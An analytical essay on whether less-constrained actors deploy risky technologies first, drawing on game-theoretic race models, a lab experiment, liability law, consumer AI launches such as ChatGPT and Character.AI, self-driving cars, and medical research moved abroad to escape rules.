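The ballistic missile race of the 1950s shows that beliefs about position matter as well as position itself. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about missile production, and in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up its own force quickly. When it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

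Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a case of a state taking risks because it thought it was far behind. The case fits their model only loosely, because the model is about neglecting safety to be first with a new technology, whereas the American response they describe was mostly an increase in the number of missiles. They also give only one historical case for each combination of information (public or private) and gap (small or large), so the cases illustrate the model but hardly test it.

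An actor's position in the race complicates matched comparisons. If a laggard deploys first and the leader holds back, the laggard will look less constrained by temperament or law, although it might also have held back had it been ahead. Records of what each actor believed about the other's progress can help separate these explanations. So can evidence of whether the laggard was also lax in fields where it had no rival.

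### When safer technology raises the risk

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the danger and may even increase it. This effect, which they call risk compensation, can happen when competitors have so far avoided the riskiest version of the technology.

Suppose the most powerful version of a weapon has a 10% chance of causing a shared disaster. Two states consider that too dangerous and use a weaker version with a 2% chance. Researchers then reduce the risk of the powerful version to 6%. If either state decides the advantage is now worth the risk and switches, the chance of disaster triples to 6%, even though the research worked. If the states had already been using the powerful version, the same research would have cut the risk from 10% to 6%.

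Publishing safety research could in this way bring forward the first use of a dangerous technology, and the most risk-tolerant competitor would probably be the first to find using it acceptable. Whether this cancels out the improvement in safety depends on how many actors are close to deciding to use the technology. The example above assumes that a state is, so it may overstate the usual effect.

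### More competitors, and competitors nobody trusts

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

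They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical threshold, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms still race. A crowded industry can therefore behave recklessly even if no firm in it is inherently reckless. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the threshold.

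*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines trust between two firms developing a technology. Each firm keeps advancing the technology until it decides to stop, which it can do only once. A firm that stops keeps earning profits from what it has built, but the danger continues until both have stopped. The danger comes from development, not deployment, so the model addresses a slightly different question from who deploys first. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

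If each firm can see immediately when its rival stops, both develop the technology only up to a point. Even a monopolist would develop it to some extent. If the news arrives very slowly, both firms may continue forever, which makes a disaster certain. Faster news usually helps, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be the kind of firm that never stops. If the firms consider this likely enough, neither stops and disaster is again certain, even if both would have been glad to stop together. A rival's reputation for recklessness can therefore cause much of the damage that actual recklessness would. A pioneer who claims to have acted because a rival was ruthless may sincerely believe this and still be wrong about the rival.

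Competition can also slow deployment. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) compare competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. Competitors deploy too early when being first brings a large advantage, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk themselves, and then too few enter the market. When firms are waiting rather than racing, the first to deploy may well be the one with the least to lose from an early failure.

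### People playing a race

These models assume that actors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han used the game of safe and unsafe development described earlier to test how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had advanced further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players shared it. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

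Players could do best by being slightly less careful than their opponent. In a game of the expected length, nine rounds, one unsafe move was enough to beat someone who always played safe, and even at the 90% level it carried only a 10% risk of a setback. But if both players kept undercutting each other, they did badly. Two players who always chose safe would each earn 59 units, while two who always chose unsafe would average about 7 units each at the 90% level. At the 10% level, however, two who always chose unsafe would average 61 units each, slightly more than if both had played safe.

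From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. The hypothesis that they would play safe more often at 90% was one of the preregistered hypotheses that failed. Players did respond somewhat to the danger, since they chose the unsafe option 64% of the time at a 10% level that the researchers added later.

The researchers had also expected a player's appetite for risk to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They measured it by asking participants to choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment of 28 units to a coin toss for 2 or 70. The estimates are precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. The odds of an unsafe move were probably at most about 30% higher for those who chose the riskiest gamble than for those who chose the certain payment. However, a single choice of gamble is a crude measure of appetite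 for risk.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In the fullest version of the main analysis, when a player had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. In the preregistered form of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the figure falls to about 1.3 and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

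*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* provides weaker evidence for this claim than its title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen the safe option, players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe one. This result is just significant in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). In a simpler model that does not separate rounds by what both players did in the previous round, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option.

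The rules guaranteed that winners had played unsafe more often than losers, because both players in a pair had the same number of rounds and an unsafe move was the only way to advance faster. The game is therefore like the two-team calculation above without differences in skill, where the laxer team always wins. It selected for unsafe play, but apparently not for people who like taking risks.

The experiment also cannot show that rivalry makes people take more risks, because everyone had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group whose members developed the technology alone. The experiment cannot establish that one player's unsafe move caused the other's either, because both players were reacting to everything that had happened in the game so far.

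Firms and states differ from these players in ways that could make them more or less cautious. They have lawyers and safety staff who can object, and they may lose their reputation or be sued if something goes wrong. They also have far more than £2 at stake and can usually pass some of the harm on to others. Unlike the players, who could see every move their opponent had made, they often don't know how close their rivals are.

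The experiment is least informative about differences in constraint, because both players in each pair followed the same rules and faced the same maximum risk. Penalising only one player in each pair for a setback would come much closer to testing selection. If the unpenalised player then won more often, and that player's lead shrank when skill counted for more, the results would give the two-team calculation some support from human behaviour.

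## Having less to lose: small firms, large firms and consumer AI

Two firms can be subject to the same law and still face very different penalties, because a court can't collect more than a firm owns. An actor is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, so they may take up an activity too dangerous to be worthwhile, or take too little care.

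Suppose a product would earn $6 million but has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so the product does more harm than good. If a firm has assets of A and cares only about its average profit, it expects to make

$6 million − 1% × (A or $1 billion, whichever is smaller)

A firm with $5 billion in assets would have to pay for all the harm, so it expects to lose $4 million overall and doesn't launch. A firm with $50 million in assets can lose only that amount, so a 1% chance of harm gives it an expected loss of $500,000. It expects to gain $5.5 million overall and launches, even though both firms have the same information and attitude to risk. Any other such firm with less than $600 million in assets would also launch.

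Suppose $3 million of safety work would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The large firm expects to make $2 million from the safer version, so it does the work and then launches. The small firm expects to make $2.95 million from the safer version but $5.5 million from the dangerous one, so it skips the work. If the work takes a year, the small firm launches a year earlier.

Those figures are for strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, because taking precautions then removes a firm's liability instead of only making it less likely. In the example, the safety work becomes worthwhile for firms with more than $300 million, compared with about $333 million under strict liability, so the firm with $50 million skips it under either rule.

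Such a firm also has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full coverage would go towards damages the firm could never have paid itself. This weak incentive is one reason some laws make insurance compulsory.

The economist Randolph Beard argued in 1990 that a firm close to bankruptcy may take as much care as society would want, or even more. It would lose its cash after a bad accident anyway, so spending some of that cash on precautions costs it less than the amount it spends. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon reply in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (1997) that a firm acting for its shareholders would pay out its spare cash as dividends before victims could claim it. Beard's argument may apply better to a start-up that keeps its investors' money in the bank to fund growth.

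Wealthy owners can also arrange to have little to lose. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes New York taxi owners in the 1990s who borrowed against their medallions, the operating licences worth about $275,000 each, which left accident victims little to seize. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each. The law professor Steven Schwarcz doubts that such schemes are widespread among corporations, because they bring taxes, bad publicity and the risk of personal or criminal liability.

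### Reputation as an asset

Shavell's reasoning applies to losing customers' trust as well as to losing money. After an accident, a start-up can lose only the reputation it has built so far, while an established company can also lose sales of products that had nothing to do with the accident.

Unlike compensation, a loss of reputation can cost a firm much more than the harm it caused. Suppose a product would earn $6 million and has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in harm. The expected harm is only $1 million, so the product is worth launching. But a company that would also lose $2 billion in other sales if the harm occurred has an expected cost of $21 million, so it doesn't launch. Limited assets can make a small firm too careless, while reputation can make a large one too careful. The small firm launches first in both cases, so the order alone is not enough to tell which firm made the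 mistake.

### Hazardous industries in the United States

In the best-known test of the theory, *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980, when employers' potential liability to their workers rose sharply. They measured hazard by how often an industry's workers came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens. Cancers can take decades to appear, which gives a firm time to close before anyone sues it.

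One study found that small firms entered the more hazardous industries at a higher rate. According to Che and Spier, it attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large companies handing over their risky work.

The entry of small firms is not enough to prove that large firms were shedding dangerous work. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, note that Ringleb and Wiggins do not report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. A subsidiary may protect its parent's assets, but it is hardly an independent actor with its own view of the risk. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, shows that greater liability can attract new firms even when every firm can pay its damages in full. If liability makes it cheaper to produce on a smaller scale, existing firms shrink and leave room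 for new ones.

Van 't Veld and colleagues offer another explanation, which does involve bankruptcy. Small firms that can avoid paying some of the damages they owe have lower costs, so they can undercut larger competitors without taking over any of their work. But liability favours the large firm if a firm twice the size has no more accidents in total for the same safety spending per unit of output. This may be partly why the evidence differs between industries. Che and Spier cite a 2002 study by Brooks, which found that oil companies had on the whole brought more of their operations in-house as liability increased.

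Barney, Edwards and Ringleb offer more direct support in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*. They found that firms facing legal claims over hazardous materials were less likely to keep all stages of production in-house. But they used the same data as Ringleb and Wiggins, so the two findings are not wholly independent.

In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) studied injuries from chemical spills in American states between 1987 and 1995. In states with strict liability for pollution, having 1% more small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no clear difference. In states with a negligence rule, having more large plants was associated with more injuries. These results are consistent with strict liability pushing dangerous work towards small firms, though Alberini and Austin did not observe any firm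 moving it. Strict liability still seems to have reduced injuries overall, once they accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it.

They also describe an extreme case, in which Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone itself in 1973 and contracted the work to a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Pesticide dust covered the factory floor, and fumes from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The federal environmental regulator fined the small company $3.8 million, but by then it was worth $32, and it never paid.

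The clearest evidence that protection from liability changes behaviour comes from a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that made it harder, in some parts of the country, to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared affected subsidiaries with others before and after the decision. Stronger protection raised toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, apparently because firms invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more. In a presentation of the results, Akey and Appel reported that the subsidiaries closest to insolvency accounted for the increase, as Shavell's model predicts.

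All of these studies concern established hazards. They give good reason to think that actors with less to lose take less care, but they don't show that such actors deploy new technologies first.

### Five comparisons in consumer AI

AI products allow a closer test, because several times a large company has announced a system but not released it, and a smaller company has then released something similar. The exact date of a decision to hold back is rarely public, so the table measures the gap from when the large company is known to have had the technology.

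| Technology | Who held back | Who went first | Gap | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | Google, by 2011; Facebook also kept its tool internal | Clearview AI, publicly known in January 2020 | Up to nine years | Privacy suits and a British fine, still in dispute in 2026 |
| Chatbots with personalities | Google, whose researchers described their Meena chatbot in January 2020 | Character.AI, September 2022 | 32 months | Families sued from October 2024 and agreed to settle in January 2026 |
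| General chatbots | Google, which announced LaMDA in May 2021 | OpenAI, with ChatGPT in November 2022 | 18 months | Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023 |
| Image generation | OpenAI, which put DALL-E 2 behind a waiting list in April 2022; Google, which announced Imagen in May 2022 but did not release it | Stability AI, with Stable Diffusion in August 2022 | Three to five months | OpenAI dropped its waiting list in September 2022 |
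| Voice cloning | OpenAI, which developed Voice Engine in late 2022 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | Weeks | Users faked celebrities' voices within days |

The smaller or newer company went first in all five cases in the table, but the cases are not independent. Google is among the companies that held back in four of them, so the pattern may reflect Google more than large companies in general. Meena was also an early version of LaMDA, so two of the rows partly cover the same case.

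Character.AI offers the closest comparison because some of the same people worked at both the large firm and the small one. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked on Meena and LaMDA at Google and wanted to offer a chatbot to the public. When Google would not, they left in 2021 and founded a company that let users talk to invented characters. Shazeer later said that large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. The engineers' ability had hardly changed, which suggests that leaving Google was what allowed them to launch. But the most risk-tolerant members of the team may have been the ones who left, in which case their own attitudes mattered as well as Google's.

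In October 2024, more than two years after Character.AI launched, a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Other families followed. The suits also named Google, a much richer company, which had paid a reported $2.7 billion in August 2024 to license the start-up's technology and had rehired both founders. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with several families on undisclosed terms.

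Google's caution over LaMDA is well documented, and some of the evidence predates ChatGPT's release. O'Brien (2023), in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT*, quotes an interview that Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, gave the Associated Press four weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Asked whether people should be able to mass-produce text without controls, he answered "no, not at this stage" and said it would not be responsible for Google to drive that.

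After ChatGPT's success, Google put more emphasis on the risk to itself. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* (2022) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to be conservative because of its size and the risk to its reputation. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes Dean as saying that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". This is almost exactly the reputation argument above, but staff were accusing Pichai and Dean of missing an opportunity, so the executives had an obvious reason to make it.

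OpenAI could have paid substantial damages, since Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it in 2019, so it was not judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. Its advantage was that few people expected anything of it yet. When Google hurriedly announced Bard in February 2023, an advertisement showed the chatbot making a false claim about a space telescope, and the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about $100 billion in a day. ChatGPT had been making similar mistakes for two months without a comparable loss to OpenAI. The error probably doesn't account for Alphabet's whole fall, because investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft, which had announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine that week.

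In image generation, OpenAI was among the more cautious firms. It expanded access to DALL-E 2 gradually while it worked on filters against violent, sexual and deceptive pictures, and Google withheld Imagen because of possible misuse and biases in its training data. Midjourney, a small independent company, opened its image generator to the public in July 2022. In August, Stability AI, a London start-up, went further by letting anyone download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computer. Users could switch off its safety filter, and nobody could recall the copies. About five weeks later, OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone. It said better safety systems had made this possible, but competition may well have hastened the decision.

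**Voice cloning** is the weakest of the five comparisons, because OpenAI's restraint did not decide who went first. In March 2024 OpenAI revealed a system that could imitate a voice from a 15-second recording, and said it had shared it with only a small group of partners because of the potential for misuse. By then ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning for more than a year, and other start-ups had offered cruder versions since the late 2010s. OpenAI, the better-known company, did stay out of a market whose risks were already visible. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the primary election. The man who made the recording said he had used ElevenLabs' software. The communications regulator fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. ElevenLabs continued to grow, and a year after the calls its investors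 valued it at more than $3 billion.

Within about a year, OpenAI held back twice and went first once, with ChatGPT, so a company's size and reputation do not determine how it will treat every product.

### Other reasons a large company might wait

Google may have held back its chatbot more to protect its revenue than to protect the public. Economists since Kenneth Arrow have pointed out that a dominant firm gains less than a newcomer from a new product, because the product partly replaces the firm's existing sales. Google earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for them. O'Brien reported in early 2023 that the benefits of chatbots were clearer for Microsoft, which sells workplace software, than for Google. But lost revenue can be only part of the explanation, because Google also held back face search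 and image generation, which posed little threat to its advertising.

Slow management is another possible explanation, which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has partly endorsed. At Stanford in December 2025, he said that Google had underinvested after its researchers published the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. But he also said, according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things. The two explanations are hard to separate because a company that does not expect to release a product has little reason to invest in it.

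Pichai has given a third account, which is closer to the capability explanation. In October 2025, according to NDTV, he said that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway, and that the version it had in 2022 was not yet good enough for people to accept from Google. ChatGPT also made things up, but users accepted it from OpenAI. If people hold a large company to a higher standard, a start-up can release a system that they would not yet accept from Google.

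Google's response to ChatGPT suggests that lack of ability was not the main obstacle. Its managers declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, and it opened Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. Employees called the February demonstration "demoralizing" (Mollman, 2023, in Fortune). Protecting its search business had been a reason for Google to wait while no one else had a popular chatbot, but it became a reason to hurry once ChatGPT threatened that business, as the loosened-rules account would predict.

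Some large companies did not wait. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* recalls that Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016, and that within 24 hours it was producing racist messages. Meta, Facebook's parent company, opened its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to the American public in August 2022, a month before Character.AI's launch and nearly four months before ChatGPT's. In November it released Galactica, a model for writing about science, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days of criticism. Strictly speaking, then, Meta released a chatbot based on a large language model before either start-up did. People remember ChatGPT as the first partly because it was the first to become widely popular.

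These exceptions weaken any general rule that small firms go first. They fit the reputation argument a little better, since Meta's reputation had already suffered from years of scandals and Meta had no search engine that users relied on for correct answers. But such differences are easy to find after the fact, and the reputation argument would be weak if it could explain either outcome this way.

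Waiting does not seem to have done Google lasting damage. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) described a resurgence at the company, then worth $3.9 trillion, and an enthusiastic reception for its Gemini models.

### Uber and Waymo

Self-driving cars are the most important counterexample. The company that moved fastest was large, and it caused a death and then gave up, while a more patient competitor came to lead the industry.

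Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In December it started a similar service in San Francisco without the testing permit that California required, arguing that it did not need one because a person was always supervising the car. Permit holders had to report crashes and the times a human driver took control. California revoked the registration of Uber's 16 cars after a week, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor had publicly invited the company.

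On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. The board gave the employee's inattention as the immediate cause, but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's lack of oversight.

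Arizona suspended Uber's testing. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber returned to the road on a much smaller scale, then handed its self-driving division to another developer, Aurora, in a deal announced in December 2020.

Waymo grew out of a project that Google started in 2009. It did not invite members of the public to ride until April 2017, when it recruited volunteers around Phoenix. Later that year it began testing cars there with nobody in the driver's seat, and in October 2020 it opened a fully driverless service to the general public. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It has still had safety problems, including cars illegally passing stopped school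 buses, which led it to recall its software in December 2025.

Which company went first depends on what counts as the technology. Of the two, Uber was first to carry the public in a self-driving car with a human supervisor, which fits the selection claim, but Waymo was first to do it without one, which goes against the claim. Both companies operated in Arizona, so the state's weak rules can't explain the difference between them.

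Uber was not judgment-proof either. Investors valued it at almost $70 billion, and it could easily pay for the harm one car might do. Travis Kalanick, its chief executive at the time of the San Francisco launch, had said the company's survival depended on self-driving cars, because a competitor without drivers to pay could undercut its fares. Uber had a great deal to lose, but it believed it would lose its business if it waited. Waymo's parent, by contrast, had a profitable search business that did not depend on self-driving cars and could fund more than a decade of losses.

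The harm was also much easier to see than in the AI cases. Cameras recorded the crash, the police knew whose car it was, and Arizona stopped the tests eight days later. A chatbot's effect on a teenager or the source of a cloned voice takes longer to trace, so a careless company that enters those markets first has more time to grow before it faces consequences.

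## Moving to places with weaker rules: human experimentation

When California revoked the registration of Uber's self-driving cars in 2016, the company trucked them to Arizona. This is regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or restructuring an activity so that weaker rules apply to it. Some of the best-documented cases come from medicine, where arbitrage usually happens in four steps.

1. A researcher or company believes that a procedure is ready to try on people.
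2. An ethics committee, regulator or legislature at home blocks the procedure or delays it.
3. The researcher finds a place where the law doesn't cover the procedure, where reviewers know less about it, or where nobody checks.
4. The result comes home as a published finding, a product or a baby.

The process can fail at any stage. Some procedures need equipment or specialists that are hard to move. Foreign reviewers may also refuse approval, and the results lose much of their value if regulators and journals at home won't accept them.

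Schroeder (2018), in *Putting an end to ethics dumping*, defines ethics dumping as exporting to low- and middle-income countries research practices that would be unacceptable in rich ones. Regulatory arbitrage is broader, because it can also happen between two rich countries and the rule that someone escapes may be a bad one. Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues analysed 28 cases of ethics dumping and found problems such as double standards, patronising conduct and a lack of transparency. They chose the cases because ethics dumping had occurred, so the cases can't show how common it is.

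The table compares five first uses with later use elsewhere under fuller review.

| Procedure | First use | Later use elsewhere | Gap | Did the pioneer move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human heart transplant | Cape Town, December 1967 | Stanford, January 1968 | Five weeks | No |
| Gene therapy with recombinant DNA | Israel and Italy, July 1980 | United States, September 1990 | Ten years | Yes |
| Contraceptive pill, large trials | Puerto Rico, April 1956 | Approval across the United States, 1960 | Four years | Yes |
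| Mitochondrial replacement to prevent disease | Mexico, with a birth in April 2016 | Britain, first births announced in 2023 | About seven years | Yes |
| Babies from edited embryos | China, 2018 | None known | None yet | No |

### The first human heart transplant

On 3 December 1967 Christiaan Barnard, a surgeon at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town, transplanted the heart of a young woman who had been hit by a car into Louis Washkansky, a grocer dying of heart failure. Many surgeons had expected Norman Shumway of Stanford University to perform the first human heart transplant. Shumway had spent years developing the operation in dogs with Richard Lower, and Stanford Medicine's *Magical moment* describes him as the leader of the race. Barnard had gained some of his experience in Lower's laboratory in Virginia. Shumway performed his first human transplant 34 days after Barnard's.

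A common explanation is that South Africa had a looser definition of death. According to *A Pioneer of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, South African doctors could declare a patient dead once the brain had died, while American doctors had to wait for the heart to stop. The Conversation's *Chimps, racism and the definition of death* argues that the looser rule helped Barnard, who needed only the approval of the state's forensic pathologist.

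Events in the operating theatre cast doubt on this explanation. *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation* points out that South Africa had no law on brain death. Patients were legally dead when a physician declared them dead. According to the biographical article *Christiaan Barnard*, Barnard thought this allowed him to rely on brain death but wanted to be sure of avoiding legal trouble. He disconnected the ventilator and waited about six minutes for the heart to stop, which would have satisfied the American rule too. Barnard's brother Marius, who assisted, said decades later that they had injected potassium to stop the heart. If that is true, Barnard took more freedom than the usual account suggests.

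American law did not change in the five weeks before Shumway operated, so it can't have been an absolute barrier. But uncertainty about the law had already affected American surgeons. In 1964 James Hardy's team in Mississippi decided it could not switch off a donor's ventilator and would have to wait for the heart to stop on its own. According to *History of Heart Transplantation*, the team thought a donor's heart was unlikely to stop just when a recipient needed it. Hardy used a chimpanzee's heart instead, and the patient died within hours. Shumway responded that "perhaps the cardiac surgeon should pause", according to the Heart of Cape Town Museum's *The Timeline*. In 1966 Adrian Kantrowitz had a donor and a recipient ready in Brooklyn, but colleagues insisted on waiting until the donor's heart stopped, and by then it was unusable.

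Surgeons who performed early heart transplants risked legal trouble. After Juro Wada performed Japan's first in 1968, he was accused of murder, and it took years to clear him. No surgeon in Japan attempted another until 1999. In Virginia, a donor's family sued Lower, who won the case in 1972.

Barnard also answered to fewer people. *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation* quotes a suggestion that doctors' authority was still unchallenged in South Africa, and notes that Barnard did not depend on the US Congress or the National Institutes of Health for money. The case gives some support to selection, because the best-prepared team did not go first and the surgeon who did was less constrained. But each team had to wait for a suitable donor and recipient, so the five-week gap between them could easily be luck. Kantrowitz, who worked under American rules,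 transplanted a heart into a baby only three days after Barnard's operation.

Washkansky died of pneumonia after 18 days. Surgeons around the world performed about 100 heart transplants in 1968, but most patients soon died and nearly all hospitals stopped doing them. Shumway continued, and his group did much of the work that eventually made the operation routine.

### Martin Cline's gene therapy

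Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, is the clearest case of a researcher going abroad after meeting resistance at home. In 1980 he tried to treat two young women with beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, by inserting working genes into their bone marrow cells. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* gives a detailed account based partly on NIH files.

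Cline and his colleagues had applied to UCLA's ethics committee in May 1979. Their main evidence was a mouse experiment in which the inserted gene worked weakly and briefly, even though the researchers had used radiation and a drug to favour the treated cells. The committee wanted outside experts to review the plan. Cline caused some of the delay himself by resisting this review, because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. The committee let him reject direct competitors as reviewers, but all four experts it consulted judged the experiment premature.

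On 10 July 1980, while UCLA's committee was still considering his application, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman at Hadassah University Hospital in Israel. He treated a 16-year-old in Naples the following week. The committee rejected his application the day after he finished.

Cline had promised UCLA that he would cut the DNA into fragments first, which would have taken the experiment outside the rules on recombinant DNA. He made the same promise in Israel, where it was important to the hospital's approval. He then used intact recombinant DNA without telling his collaborators or the patients. The experiment went ahead partly because Cline had misled the Israeli reviewers, and a hospital with stricter rules might have believed him too.

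The experiment produced almost no useful knowledge. The Israeli patient was later hospitalized with a dangerous heart rhythm, probably because of her disease, but the experiment's design made it impossible to rule out the treatment as the cause. Both women later benefited greatly from a more conventional therapy.

In October 1980, the Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* reported that Cline was the first scientist known to have performed genetic engineering on humans. American rules on human subjects applied to him even in Israel and Italy. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to new grant applications.

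Nobody had a treatment that was ready, and Cline went first by lowering the standard of readiness. His case therefore does not show that a lax researcher beat an equally able but careful one. NIH responded by setting up a review process for gene therapy, including a document with more than 100 questions for researchers. In September 1990 doctors at NIH treated Ashanti DeSilva, a four-year-old with a severe immune deficiency, in the first approved gene therapy trial. DeSilva improved, but she was also taking an enzyme drug, so it is hard to say how much the gene therapy contributed.

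Gene therapy trials could be dangerous even with federal approval. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer with a mild form of a liver disease, died in an approved trial at the University of Pennsylvania.

### Going around a legal ban

By the mid-1950s the American biologist Gregory Pincus and the gynaecologist John Rock had a hormone pill that appeared to stop ovulation, but they worked in Massachusetts, where distributing contraceptives was a crime. Rock gave the pill to a small group of patients in an infertility study, and the two men also tested it on patients in a state psychiatric hospital. For a large contraception trial they went to Puerto Rico, an American territory that had legalised birth control in 1937 and had a network of clinics.

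The trial began in April 1956 in a housing project near San Juan. The women knew the pill was meant to prevent pregnancy, but the researchers did not tell them it was experimental. The pill contained far more hormone than modern pills do. Edris Rice-Wray, the doctor in charge, found that it prevented pregnancy, but about 17% of the women complained of nausea, dizziness, headaches or other side effects. She concluded that it caused too many side effects to be generally acceptable. Pincus and Rock thought many of the complaints were psychological. Later accounts report that three women died during the trials and that nobody performed autopsies, so it is unknown whether the pill was responsible.

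The results led to a product in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the pill for menstrual disorders in 1957 and for contraception in 1960.

Pincus and Rock moved their trials to escape a ban on contraception that many people now consider unjust, so the move itself is not evidence of recklessness. Their failure to inform the women is a better reason to criticise them. But American law did little to protect research subjects at the time, and the tests on psychiatric patients suggest that they might have treated poor women in Massachusetts no better.

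Mitochondrial replacement is a closer comparison because another country allowed the procedure under supervision. Mitochondria are small structures that supply cells with energy and carry a few genes of their own, which a child inherits from the mother. If those genes are faulty, doctors can move the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people.

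John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, used the method for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disorder of the nervous system. American law prevented the FDA from considering such a procedure. Zhang's team created the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother's womb in Mexico, and a boy was born in April 2016. Zhang told New Scientist that Mexico had "no rules". The legal scholars César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano argued the next year that the procedure had broken Mexican regulations on reproductive research. If they are right, weak enforcement mattered more than a gap in the law.

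Zhang had done this once before. After the FDA asserted its authority over related techniques in 2001, Zhang and American colleagues worked with doctors in Guangzhou, China, on a pregnancy that they reported in 2003. None of the fetuses survived, and China later prohibited the technique.

Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015 after years of scientific reviews and public consultation. Its fertility regulator licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and decides on each patient separately. The regulator announced the first births in 2023, and in July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight babies from 22 women treated. All eight were healthy at birth. Some had no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood. In others it made up as much as 16% of their mitochondrial DNA, well below the level at which mitochondrial diseases usually appear.

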